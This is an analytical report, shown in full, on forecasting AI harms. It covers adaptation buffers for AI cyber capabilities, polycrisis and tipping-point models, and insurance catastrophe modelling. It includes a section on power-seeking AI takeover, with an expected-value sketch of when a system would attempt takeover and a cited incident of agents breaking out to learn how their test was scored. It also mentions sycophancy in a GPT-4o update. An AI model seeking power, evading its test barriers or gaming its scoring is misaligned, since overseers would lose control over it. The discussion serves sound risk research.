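Restricting a model helps only if defenders prepare before attackers have an equivalent. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this period an adaptation buffer. It starts when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when the capability is widely available.

The buffer exists because training the best model gets more expensive every year, while matching what the best model could do a few years ago gets cheaper. Toner points out that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip within a couple of years. Governments can track a few huge clusters, but she thinks that keeping a fixed level of capability out of everyone's hands would require controls that grew more intrusive and less effective over time. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium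 each year, until inspectors had to worry about the traces in ordinary soil.

She suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Companies can delay the wide release of a capability, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and researchers can foresee it earlier. Researchers can do this by counting the steps a model completes as well as the attacks it completes. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished AISI's simulation, but it got halfway on average, which was a warning that a modestly better model might finish. She recommends that governments use the buffer to train the operators of power grids and similar services, encourage new defensive tools, and plan how to recover from a major attack.

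Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make a broader proposal in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, which defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. In the terms of the multiplication model, adaptation lowers the harm rate or the severity but doesn't change exposure. The measures they describe avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. For software, keeping code out of attackers' reach would avoid some attacks, alarms inside the network would defend against others, and backups that let a hospital restore its records would remedy the harm. They also describe a repeating cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses and carrying them out. A society that can complete this cycle quickly needs less warning of each new capability.

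### Four to seven months

The buffer for Mythos depends largely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company can monitor the users of a closed model, ban some of them and withdraw the model altogether. It can do none of this once it publishes the weights, because people can remove the safeguards and run their own copies in private.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. In the longer simulations it matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. It was therefore four to seven months behind the closed models, whereas the open models of early and mid-2025 had been six to ten months behind.

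Counting from 7 April, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive between early August and early November 2026 with a lag of four to seven months, or between October 2026 and February 2027 with the older lag of six to ten months. In June, Anthropic estimated that many other companies would have such models within six to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. AISI warned against treating its measurement as a forecast, because the open models had been catching up with systems from before the jump in the spring.

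The answer depends heavily on the capability in question, as Kimi K3's results show. Moonshot released the model in July, and TechInformed reports that it later published the weights, making the model downloadable. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, which no model had done before April, in one of ten attempts. On a test of turning 41 known flaws into working attacks, however, it never gained full control of the target, the most serious result. The most capable models did so for an average of 20 flaws. The buffer may therefore already have run out for attacks on small, badly defended networks, but as of August it had not run out for turning known flaws into attacks that gain full control.

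Cheap attempts also matter because attackers can repeat them. AISI estimated that a full run of the simulation cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. If an attack has a 3% chance of success, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has about a 46% chance of succeeding at least once, provided nobody notices the failures. Twenty runs with GLM-5.2 would cost about $920.

By May, GPT-5.5 had equalled Mythos Preview's first score on The Last Ones, and by August four publicly released closed models had completed it. The testers had switched off these models' safeguards, which are on in the public versions. So since the spring, the buffer has depended partly on how well several companies' safeguards work, as well as on Anthropic's choice of customers.

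Defenders got a lot done in that time. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, a figure Anthropic compiled from a survey of some of them. In October the company opened a programme that lets vetted security teams apply to use its strongest models with fewer safeguards.

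The number of flaws found is the wrong measure of progress, though, because a flaw remains until someone fixes it. If open-source maintainers had another four to seven months to patch the 4,458 flaws, they would have to fix between 150 and 260 a week, which is seven to 11 times their known pace. This estimate excludes newly reported flaws.

### Resilience or restriction

Anthropic's approach was temporary, and some people want governments to restrict dangerous models more firmly. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue against this in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's risks are unusual enough to justify extraordinary government action because its dangerous abilities can surprise even the people who build it.

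Kapoor and Narayanan's main argument is that restriction depends on a single barrier. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no physical equivalent and the techniques for building it are well known. If restriction delays the spread of AI by only a few months, governments that rely on it will be tempted to go further, by licensing models, banning open weights and controlling what researchers publish. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could still make these measures ineffective. Kapoor and Narayanan would instead spread the defences across society, so that if one fails, the others still work. These defences include better patching, rewards for people who report flaws, and AI-assisted security tests for schools, hospitals and small businesses.

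Kapoor and Narayanan also point to a precedent. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have been far better than people at finding certain kinds of flaw. These tools have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier changes were painful (in the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds could take down major websites), and they expect another rough period for organisations with weak defences.

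The main reply is that people might not build the defences in time. Toner opposes indefinite restriction but warns that the buffer may be too short, or the repairs too hard, to prevent enormous damage. A new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. She is even more pessimistic about a world in which several such threats arrive within a few years.

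The precedent fits some of the evidence from 2026 much better than the rest. It fits Mozilla's case well, because the same organisation found 271 flaws and fixed them. When Anthropic uses its powerful tool to find a flaw in a volunteer's project, the volunteer has to fix it. Hospitals are in a still worse position, because most of their software comes from other companies, so they have to wait for a patch and then find someone to install it.

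Both sides accept that a short delay can help. Kapoor and Narayanan say that testing models before release could give defenders more time, and Toner favours limited restrictions for the same reason. They would disagree with Thompson about what to do if the repairs are unfinished when the delay ends. Any one government would find it difficult to extend the restrictions, since the strongest open-weight model in AISI and CAISI's comparison came from Beijing.

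But Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative also needs governments to act, and they acknowledge how little has happened. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, which the American federal government has struggled with for decades. Their example of federal progress on AI and cybersecurity is a letter in which members of Congress asked the government to coordinate better.

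## When separate harms draw on the same capacity to respond

The legislators who would have to fund better software defences also have to deal with fraud, wrong welfare decisions, job losses and other disruption from AI. A government that could cope with any one of these problems might not cope with all of them in the same year. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, uses this possibility to explain how AI could cause a catastrophe without any single disastrous failure. A polycrisis is a set of crises that interact so that together they do more harm than the sum of what each would do alone.

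### Bales's three claims

Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, examines the claims that AI will cause several distinct harms, that these harms will interact and so do much more damage than they would separately, and that the combined damage will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, such as through extinction, a permanent dictatorship or an irreversible collapse of civilisation.

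He argues only that such a polycrisis is plausible enough to study, not that it is likely, just as NASA studies the ways a space mission could fail without expecting it to fail. He assumes, without defending these assumptions, that in the coming decades AI will quickly become more capable and far more widely used, but no single government or company will dominate the world, change will be slow enough for people to engage with it, and AI agents won't have insatiable goals. This excludes the best-known stories of AI catastrophe, in which one system suddenly becomes powerful enough to take over, so people who find those stories far-fetched can still take his argument seriously.

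The claim that AI will cause several harms is easy to accept. Bales lists cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, unemployment or lower wages, and the concentration of wealth and power. The argument requires only that enough of these happen.

Some of these harms require neither a malicious user nor a faulty system. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) calls such risks structural, to distinguish them from misuse and accidents. They arise when AI changes the conditions in which people, companies or states act. GovAI's summary of the article gives nuclear deterrence as an example. If AI helped one country find another's hidden missiles, the second country might feel pressure to fire early in a crisis, before it lost them, even if the software had worked perfectly and nobody had used it to attack. This danger would not appear in an incident database,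 and there would be no error rate to multiply.

### Two loads on one buffer

For two harms, A and B, the claim about interaction is that this quantity is large:

extra harm from interaction = harm from A and B together − harm from A alone − harm from B alone

Two harms can interact directly. For example, a cyberattack could release the knowledge needed to build a weapon that AI had helped to develop. But Bales relies mainly on a more general mechanism, where some harms make others worse by reducing society's capacity to respond.

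The buffer model, in which harm gets through only when the load exceeds capacity, can be extended to show this. Suppose a government can handle 100 units of trouble a month, and cyberattacks and job losses each cause 70.

| Situation | Load | Capacity | Harm that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks alone | 70 | 100 | 0 |
| Job losses alone | 70 | 100 | 0 |
| Both together | 140 | 100 | 40 |
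| Both together, after strain has cut capacity | 140 | 80 | 60 |

A forecaster who multiplied the past damage from each harm and added the results would predict zero damage. An analyst who also measured spare capacity could still go wrong by studying the two harms separately, because she would find 30 spare units for each and not notice that she had counted the same 100 units twice.

The last row of the table adds feedback. Suppose every three units of harm that get through destroy one unit of capacity, perhaps because exhausted staff resign. The first 40 units then remove about 13 units of capacity, which lets through another 13 units of harm, which removes about four more, and so on. This is the same kind of series as the one for forced sales in a market crash. If each unit of harm removes *c* units of capacity, and *c* is below 1, the result is

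harm that gets through = (load − original capacity) ÷ (1 − *c*)

With *c* at one third, that is 40 ÷ ⅔ = 60, and capacity settles at 80. With *c* at one half, 80 units get through. (The formula stops working once capacity reaches zero.)

The argument depends on whether the two harms draw on the same capacity. If separate teams could each handle 70 units, no harm would get through. Much expertise is separate, since nurses can't repair software and the volunteers who maintain open-source programs don't answer calls about welfare debts. Ministers' time, public money, the courts and public trust are harder to divide. Bales's example is Covid, which took up so much of Britain's governmental, medical and scientific effort that at its peaks the health system had little spare capacity. That is good evidence that one large crisis can use up capacity that other problems need, but it doesn't show that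 the harms of AI will be as large as a pandemic.

### Four ways to lose capacity

Bales describes four ways in which the harms of AI could leave society less able to respond.

- **A weakened social contract.** If AI increases unemployment and inequality, more people will try to join the elite, and many will fail. Some of them may try to overthrow it, with support from a resentful public, and the resulting unrest weakens the state.
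- **Exhausted institutions.** Companies, regulators and charities have limited resources, and what they spend on one harm they can't spend on another. A long series of disasters can also wear people down until they stop trying.
- **Insulated elites.** People with money can use private hospitals and live in gated communities. They may notice less of the harm and have less reason to act, although they hold much of the power to do so.
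- **Degraded public knowledge.** Disinformation can make people believe false things and distrust reliable sources, so that they can't agree on what the problem is.

The evidence for exhaustion is the strongest. Open-source maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down its reports of software flaws because they can't keep up. The evidence on public knowledge is weaker, and Bales himself thinks disinformation has probably had little effect on election results so far. The argument about the social contract draws on work by Peter Turchin, and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, on how inequality has destabilised societies. It applies only if AI increases inequality, and the process could take decades.

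Insulation differs from the other three because the capacity to respond still exists, but the people who control it don't use it. It also has limits, because a flaw in widely used software can shut down a private hospital as easily as a public one. Rich people therefore have more reason to care about cyberattacks than about falling wages.

### Other routes from small harms to a catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, adds an account of how the damage could build up over time. She distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, an abrupt event typically caused by a superintelligent system, from an accumulative one. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken the economy, politics and public trust until some trigger causes a collapse that society can't reverse. She argues that even a modest disturbance could be the trigger once society is fragile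 enough.

She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, which is a thought experiment and not a forecast. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals have taken over huge numbers of household devices. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, old disinformation hinders repairs, and regional conflicts turn into larger wars. The scenario doesn't illustrate her hypothesis very well, because simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too. A better illustration would be a society that survived a small attack one year and collapsed after an identical attack ten years later.

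AI can also contribute to a disaster that something else causes. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, a situation that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or makes people less able to respond to one. For example, social media algorithms might divide legislators so deeply that they can't agree on laws against a danger, or spread false claims that lead people to refuse vaccines in a pandemic. An arms race in AI might also take attention away from other threats and increase the risk of nuclear war.

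A small loss of capacity to respond can greatly increase the expected harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the world has ten dangerous outbreaks of disease in a century and contains 99% of them. On average, 0.1 outbreaks would go uncontained. If public distrust reduced the share contained to 95%, the average would rise to 0.5, five times as many, even though AI caused none of the outbreaks. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen map the causal links from present AI to pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, but their map doesn't show how strong the links are, and they deliberately say little about how AI could reduce the same dangers.

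*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over governments and companies without a crisis. People have explicit influence through means such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicit influence because these institutions need them to function. A government that depends on workers for taxes and on citizens for its army has a reason to keep them reasonably content. If AI does the work and the fighting, that reason weakens, even if elections continue. Each replacement of a person by a machine might be cheap, safe and popular, so counting AI failures would not reveal the loss.

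*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one version of this process, in which AI takes over paid work until people can't afford basic necessities. Because no single system or event causes this, making each AI system safer wouldn't prevent it. Much of the remedy would lie in how societies adopt AI and support the people it displaces.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for assuming that progress in AI continues without interruption. The criticism is stronger against Kasirzadeh's scenario, because blackouts and market crashes would also shut down data centres and cut off their funding, which might reduce the harm from AI before society collapsed. Gradual disempowerment could go much further without disrupting the industry that drives it.

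### Tipping points

Kasirzadeh's argument depends on a tipping point, a threshold beyond which a small extra push causes a large change that may persist after the push has ended. Schweitzer (2026), in *Resilience*, describes systems that stay fairly stable while shocks remain below a critical size but change abruptly to a different state when shocks exceed it. The cause can also lie inside the system, as when a few failures in a power grid overload other parts and make them fail too.

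The buffer model has a tipping point of this kind if harm destroys capacity fast enough. Suppose capacity is normally 100, and each unit of harm that gets through in one month removes two units of capacity in the next. This makes *c* equal to 2, so the earlier formula no longer applies, and harm in one month can lead to more harm in the next. An emergency then adds 15 units to the load for one month only.

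| Usual load | Harm that gets through, month by month | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0 | No visible effect |
| 90 | 5, 0 | Harm stops after one month |
| 92 | 7, 6, 4, 0 | Harm stops after three months |
| 93 | 8, 9, 11, 15, 23, 39, 71, 93 | Capacity falls to zero and stays there |

Before the emergency, no harm gets through in any of the four cases, so a forecaster who looked only at past damage couldn't tell them apart. Yet raising the usual load by one unit, from 92 to 93, turns a three-month problem into a permanent one. Once the system has broken down, capacity can't start to recover until the load falls below 50, so returning to the old load of 92 isn't enough.

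These numbers are invented, and real institutions may not have a tipping point. If *c* is below 1, the harm fades once the emergency is over. Whether society can collapse in this way therefore depends on how much capacity each failure destroys, which nobody has measured for the harms of AI.

### Measuring resilience before it fails

The table also shows that the same emergency takes longer to pass as the usual load approaches the threshold, which is a warning sign. Ecologists call this critical slowing down, and Schweitzer explains that they use it to measure resilience. If a lake recovers more slowly from each drought, it may not have fully recovered when the next one comes.

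An analyst could look for the same pattern in institutions by measuring how long hospitals take to restore normal service after cyberattacks, or how long an agency takes to clear its backlog after a sudden rise in complaints. If these times grew from year to year, capacity would probably be falling relative to the load, even if every case was eventually resolved. The shocks being compared have to be similar in size, because a slower recovery might only mean that the shock was larger.

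Recovery doesn't slow before every collapse. In the example, a system with a usual load of 85 shows no strain when the emergency adds 15 units, but an emergency of 40 units would destroy it. To detect that danger in advance, institutions would have to simulate emergencies larger than any they have recently faced.

Official records may also hide the decline. Sobkowicz (2026) argues in *Below the Surface* that this happens in scientific research, where the numbers of researchers and papers keep rising while few people check one another's results. He writes that close to 100% of funded projects report success, because the scientist, the university and the funding agency all benefit from reporting it. An agency that handles complaints about AI has a similar incentive to report that it is coping. Sobkowicz wants early-warning indicators for science, but stresses that researchers have yet to build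 and validate them. Kasirzadeh likewise considers how to find early-warning signals of an AI-related collapse an open question.

Even a clear fall in capacity wouldn't show that AI had caused it, since budget cuts and ageing populations also strain public services. Researchers would need to compare places that suffered more harm from AI with similar places that suffered less. To test whether harms interact, they could compare how well institutions deal with one harm when another is present and when it is absent. If hospitals recovered from cyberattacks just as quickly during an epidemic as at other times, that would be evidence against a shared limit. Bales and Kasirzadeh offer no measurements of this kind, so their arguments show only how capacity could fail.

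### When harm adds capacity

A polycrisis requires that harms, on balance, reduce the capacity to respond, but they can also increase it. Bales concedes that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation, which could prevent other harms, and that governments might use AI to become more capable. He sets both possibilities aside because he wants to describe how things could go badly wrong. That is reasonable for identifying a danger, but it means his paper can't be used to estimate how likely the danger is.

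In the formula, *c* is negative when harm leads people to add capacity. If they add one unit of capacity for every three units of harm that get through, then 40 ÷ 1⅓ = 30 units from the two loads of 70 get through instead of 60, and capacity rises to 110. The Flash Crash, for example, led to new safeguards.

Timing may decide which effect is larger. Exhausted staff can resign within weeks, while a new law or agency can take years. The Australian government, for example, took more than three years to stop Robodebt after its full launch. Schweitzer argues that systems in general break down quickly and recover slowly. His example is Switzerland, where voters narrowly rejected closer ties with Europe in 1992. The government negotiated other agreements, but by his account about 20 years passed before the public noticed the benefits.

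A society may become better at dealing with AI over decades and still be overwhelmed in a bad year. Schweitzer recommends slowing the breakdown so that people have time to intervene, as central banks did in the financial crisis of 2008. An adaptation buffer similarly gives people time to prepare for a new AI capability.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, so a failure in one place can spread everywhere, as Covid did. That connectedness is a good reason to expect crises to spread further, but not to last forever. Covid disrupted almost every country, but most of normal life then resumed, partly because the same connections let scientists share data and companies ship vaccines.

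### From disruption to permanent loss

A severe crisis is still far from an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines this gap and distinguishes between human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose all meaningful influence over the future and any realistic way of regaining it.

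Each of these outcomes needs its own argument. A worldwide economic crisis wouldn't necessarily cause civilisation to collapse, and a collapse wouldn't necessarily kill everyone, because people live in many places and some depend much less than others on modern infrastructure. A society that hasn't recovered after 50 years might still recover after 100, so anyone who predicts an irreversible collapse has to explain why the survivors could never rebuild.

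Sienicki and Sienicki express part of the problem as a product:

chance of an existential outcome through a catastrophe = chance of the catastrophe × chance that it leads to a permanent loss

The paper doesn't estimate the chance of a catastrophe or the chance that a catastrophe leads to a permanent loss. If these were 10% and 1%, the chance of an existential outcome would be 0.1%. But Sienicki and Sienicki note that the same institutions may support both prevention and recovery. If weaker institutions raised the two chances to 20% and 10%, the chance of an existential outcome would be 2%, or 20 times as high, while the chance of a catastrophe would only double. A loss of shared capacity can therefore increase existential risk by a much larger factor than the risk of ordinary disasters, although existential risk may start very low.

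The product leaves out existential outcomes that involve no catastrophe, such as gradual disempowerment. These need a separate estimate, and evidence about disasters helps little in making it.

Bales's own explanation is that the damage might last because AI could give a few governments, companies or people extreme power, through their better access to the technology and through surveillance and autonomous weapons. Weakened institutions would find it harder to stop them, and once in control, they could use their power to keep it. They would have a motive to make the damage permanent, whereas nobody benefits from keeping a power grid broken after a collapse.

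A polycrisis weakens states, but a lasting dictatorship needs a strong one. Bales replies that some states might weaken while others grew stronger, or that a weak state might suffer a coup whose leaders then used AI to build a strong one. Both are possible, but each adds a step to the argument. Powerful dictatorships have also fallen, and it is speculative whether AI would make future ones last indefinitely.

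He also describes a loss of control that nobody intends. Groups that let AI make decisions may outcompete those that don't, until AI makes most of the important decisions in society. Some systems would serve the narrow interests of their owners. Others would pursue targets that are easy to measure, such as economic output, at the expense of things people care about more, such as their well-being. Any group that went back to human decisions would fall behind, so everyone might keep using AI even if most people disliked the result. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument. Bales thinks a polycrisis makes this loss of control more likely because people would find it harder to identify the problem and agree on a remedy.

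### Takeover by a power-seeking AI

A capable AI system with goals people don't share could acquire power to pursue them, and then seize control of society. It could do this without first causing a growing number of smaller accidents, so present harm rates might be useless for predicting a takeover.

Suppose an AI system would gain four times as much from a successful takeover as it would lose from a failed one. At a 20% chance of success, the expected gain (0.2 × 4) equals the expected loss (0.8 × 1), so the system should try only if its chance is higher than that. If its chance is 10%, it makes no attempts. If its chance later rises to 30%, it tries, but a forecaster who multiplied the earlier rate of attempts would have predicted zero. Real AI systems may not weigh their options like this, but the example shows that a record with no attempts could mean either that a system is harmless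 or that it hasn't yet had a good enough opportunity.

Near misses can provide some evidence. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that the barriers around a capable system can fail. But the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their test was scored, so it is weak evidence about whether an AI system would seek lasting power over people.

Bales thinks that a polycrisis would make a takeover easier. Powerful people might already have given AI systems control of companies, weapons or government departments, so a system would need less ability to gain the rest. A better chance of success would also make the attempt worthwhile for a system with less desire for power. In the example, weaker institutions could raise the chance from 10% to 30% without any change in the AI. A society in crisis would also be less likely to recognise the danger, agree that it had to act, and coordinate its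 response.

Bales doesn't present this as an independent argument for expecting a takeover. Weak institutions alone won't produce an AI system that seeks power. But in a report for the research organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) argue that an ordinary malfunction could also cause people to lose control of AI. They describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough resources, permissions and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggers it.

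This state develops before any harm occurs, and people can observe parts of it directly. Stix and colleagues recommend examining where an AI system operates, what it can affect, and what it is allowed to do. A bank could list every AI system that can move money without a person's approval, and a power company could list every system that can switch off part of the grid. Those lists could grow for years without a single accident.

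## How insurers and risk assessors work without a stable loss rate

An insurer has to price the risk of an AI system before anything goes wrong. The usual method is the multiplication model, with a rate taken from past claims. This method works for car insurance because next year's drivers will crash about as often as last year's. Trout and colleagues argue in their July 2026 report on insuring AI agents that it won't work there, because the technology changes faster than claims arrive.

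### Claims about old agents

An insurer learns what an incident cost only after someone notices the harm, complains or sues, and reaches a settlement. Lawsuits often take months or years, while the length of task that agents can finish alone doubles about every four months. A two-year lawsuit would span six doublings, so by the time the insurer knew the cost of the original mistake, agents would be doing tasks 64 times as long. The risk would not necessarily be 64 times as high. The new agents could be safer or more dangerous than the old one, and the insurer couldn't tell which from the old claim.

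Other failures take even longer to become claims, because an agent can keep running normally while producing plausible but wrong work. Insurers also have trouble finding the AI claims in their records. As of March 2026, over 90% of their exposure to AI agents was in "silent coverage", meaning policies that don't mention AI and were written for other risks, such as hacking or professional mistakes.

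Trout and colleagues want insurers to test each customer's agent, track how much the customer uses it, and base the price on both. This is still the multiplication model, but a test result largely replaces the past loss rate. The method gives the insurer up-to-date information, but only about one customer at a time.

### A thousand firms

An insurer also needs to know whether its customers' losses will all come in the same year. Suppose a thousand firms each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. Then

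expected total = 1,000 × 0.01 × $1 million = $10 million a year

If the losses are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far a year's total typically is from the average, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1 losses, or about $3 million. An insurer with $20 million available for claims would run short less than once in 500 years. If one shared fault causes all the losses, there are no claims in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion of claims in the other year.

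Most AI customers fall between these extremes. Trout and colleagues report that three model providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, serve over 80% of deployments. Suppose each serves about 267 of the thousand firms and has a 1% chance per year of a fault that affects all its customers, while the other 200 firms have independent losses.

| Cause of losses | Expected loss per year | Standard deviation | Chance of losing over $20 million | Loss when a shared fault occurs |
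|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent faults | $10 million | $3 million | Under 0.2% | None |
| Faults at three providers | $10 million | $46 million | 3% | About $270 million |
| One fault shared by all | $10 million | $99 million | 1% | $1 billion |

The multiplication model gives $10 million in every row. Having three providers instead of one makes the worst loss much smaller but a large loss three times as likely. With one fault shared by all, the insurer has a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim and might conclude that it was charging too much.

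The 80% figure is uncertain. Trout and colleagues themselves list the share of agents that rely on the same three providers among the things nobody systematically tracks.

### CrowdStrike and other shared causes

The 2024 CrowdStrike outage is a precedent for this kind of loss. On 19 July the security company sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers couldn't download a repair, so staff had to fix them by hand. Trout and colleagues cite estimates of American losses in the tens of billions of dollars. They expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI disasters on that scale, but virtually none above about $50 billion.

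A model provider could cause a similar outage, or it could change a model's behaviour without any outage. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then reversed the update a week later because many users found it sycophantic. Customers can also depend on the same cloud company, since three companies supply roughly 60% of the computing, storage and networking that agents use. A shared cause could also be legal, such as a single court ruling that makes firms liable for their agents' mistakes and raises the cost of claims across an insurer's whole business.

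The danger is smaller because most companies that build applications on these models have a backup with another provider, and each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways. A backup helps in an outage, but it's less useful when the main model is running and giving bad answers, because bad answers may not trigger a switch.

For now, insurers protect themselves by excluding large failures at model providers and limiting cover to tens of millions of dollars. This keeps insurers solvent but leaves most of the loss with their customers and the people their customers harm.

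### Heavy tails

Past losses can also be misleading when they are independent, if they have a heavy tail. Statisticians often describe such losses with a Pareto distribution:

chance that a loss exceeds *x* = (*m* ÷ *x*)^*α*

Here *m* is the smallest possible loss, and a lower *α* means a heavier tail. If *α* is above 1, the average loss is *m* × *α* ÷ (*α* − 1).

With a minimum loss of $100,000 and an *α* of 1.1, half of all losses are below $188,000, but the average is $1.1 million. One loss in 100 exceeds $6.6 million, and in the long run these losses make up about two thirds of the total.

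If an insurer has recorded 100 losses, there is a 37% chance that none exceeded $6.6 million. In that case, the recorded losses will average about $380,000, roughly a third of the true average. A much longer record helps little. With 10,000 losses, there is a 37% chance that none exceeded $433 million, and the average will then be about $620,000, still far too low.

The average also depends heavily on *α*. Lowering *α* from 1.1 to 1.05 raises the average from $1.1 million to $2.1 million, and at 1 or below the average is infinite. Real losses are capped because a firm can't lose more than it owns, and an insurer can cap its payments at a lower amount. If it pays at most $10 million per loss, its expected cost falls from $1.1 million to about $470,000. The customer or the victims bear the other $630,000 or so.

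Nobody knows the right *α* for AI agents. Trout and colleagues claim only that losses could become heavy-tailed if people make little effort to control the worst ones. They also report a fall in incidents per use, but that wouldn't protect an insurer from heavy-tailed losses.

### Building a catastrophe model

Companies that insure houses against hurricanes have long had to deal with large losses that hit many customers at once. They use catastrophe models, which estimate losses from possible events as well as past ones. The method has five steps:

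1. List scenarios, such as a strong hurricane making landfall at Miami.
2. Estimate the frequency of each one from weather records and physics.
3. Add up the exposure, here the value of the insured buildings in the storm's path.
4. Estimate vulnerability, the share of that value the storm would destroy, which depends on things like roofs and building codes.
5. Plot the chance that a year's losses reach or exceed each amount.

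The same steps could work for an insurer of AI agents. All the numbers below are invented.

| Scenario | Chance per year | Exposure | Vulnerability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day-long outage at one model provider | 10% | $300 million | 5% | $15 million |
| Faulty model update at that provider | 2% | $300 million | 30% | $90 million |
| Attack that spreads between agents on all models | 0.5% | $1 billion | 40% | $400 million |

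If the scenarios are independent and each happens at most once a year, the chance of losing at least $15 million in a year is about 12%. The chance is 2.5% for $90 million and 0.5% for $400 million. Joining these points gives the curve in the last step. Insurers often use the curve to find the "1-in-100-year" loss, the largest amount that losses have at least a 1% chance of reaching in a year. Here it is $90 million, and the 1-in-250-year loss is $400 million. The expected loss is $5.3 million a year, with the largest share coming from the rarest scenario.

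Plotting is the only easy step in assessing AI risk. People can list plausible scenarios, but they may miss those that arise when AI agents from many companies interact. Trout and colleagues guess that no more than 50 people in the world study these interaction failures full-time. Nobody knows how often the worst scenarios would occur, because none has ever happened.

Insurers lack exposure figures because nobody has collected the data. To estimate exposure, they would need to know which models, cloud companies and tools their customers use, and how much traffic passes between agents. Vulnerability depends on details such as whether a customer has backups and which actions its agents can take without approval. Insurers could ask about these too, and test some of the answers by switching off a model and watching what happens. They could do much of the work on exposure and vulnerability now,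 but more record-keeping wouldn't give them the frequency of an unprecedented event.

### Asking experts for probabilities

When there is no record of past losses, risk assessors often ask experts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. 214 experts completed all three rounds.

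The survey covered 24 risks, and the experts rated the severity only of those they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would add no new measures against AI risks, and then assuming that they would add "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones.

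These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | 95% interval | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
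| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With pragmatic measures, all 24 still had at least a 5% chance, and environmental harm and inequality and unemployment stayed above 10%.

I wouldn't put these numbers straight into a catastrophe model. The intervals show how much the panel's average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far that average could be from the truth. The experts also disagreed most about the chance of the worst outcomes. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists often give extreme events much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030,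 but for a catastrophe that kills about 800 million people instead of a million.

The definition of catastrophe probably raised the ratings too. American regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so a million deaths equate to over $10 trillion, more than 100 times the $100 billion financial threshold. An expert thinking of the financial threshold would reasonably give a higher probability than one thinking of deaths.

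The ratings also can't be combined into a total risk, because the survey didn't cover how the risks were related. With 18 risks that each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the catastrophes were independent and 10% if they always happened together. Some of the risks in the survey overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both of the top two.

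The ratings are more useful for deciding what to study first, though the order depends on what the experts were asked. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th by severity, but eighth when all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most.

### The society around the model

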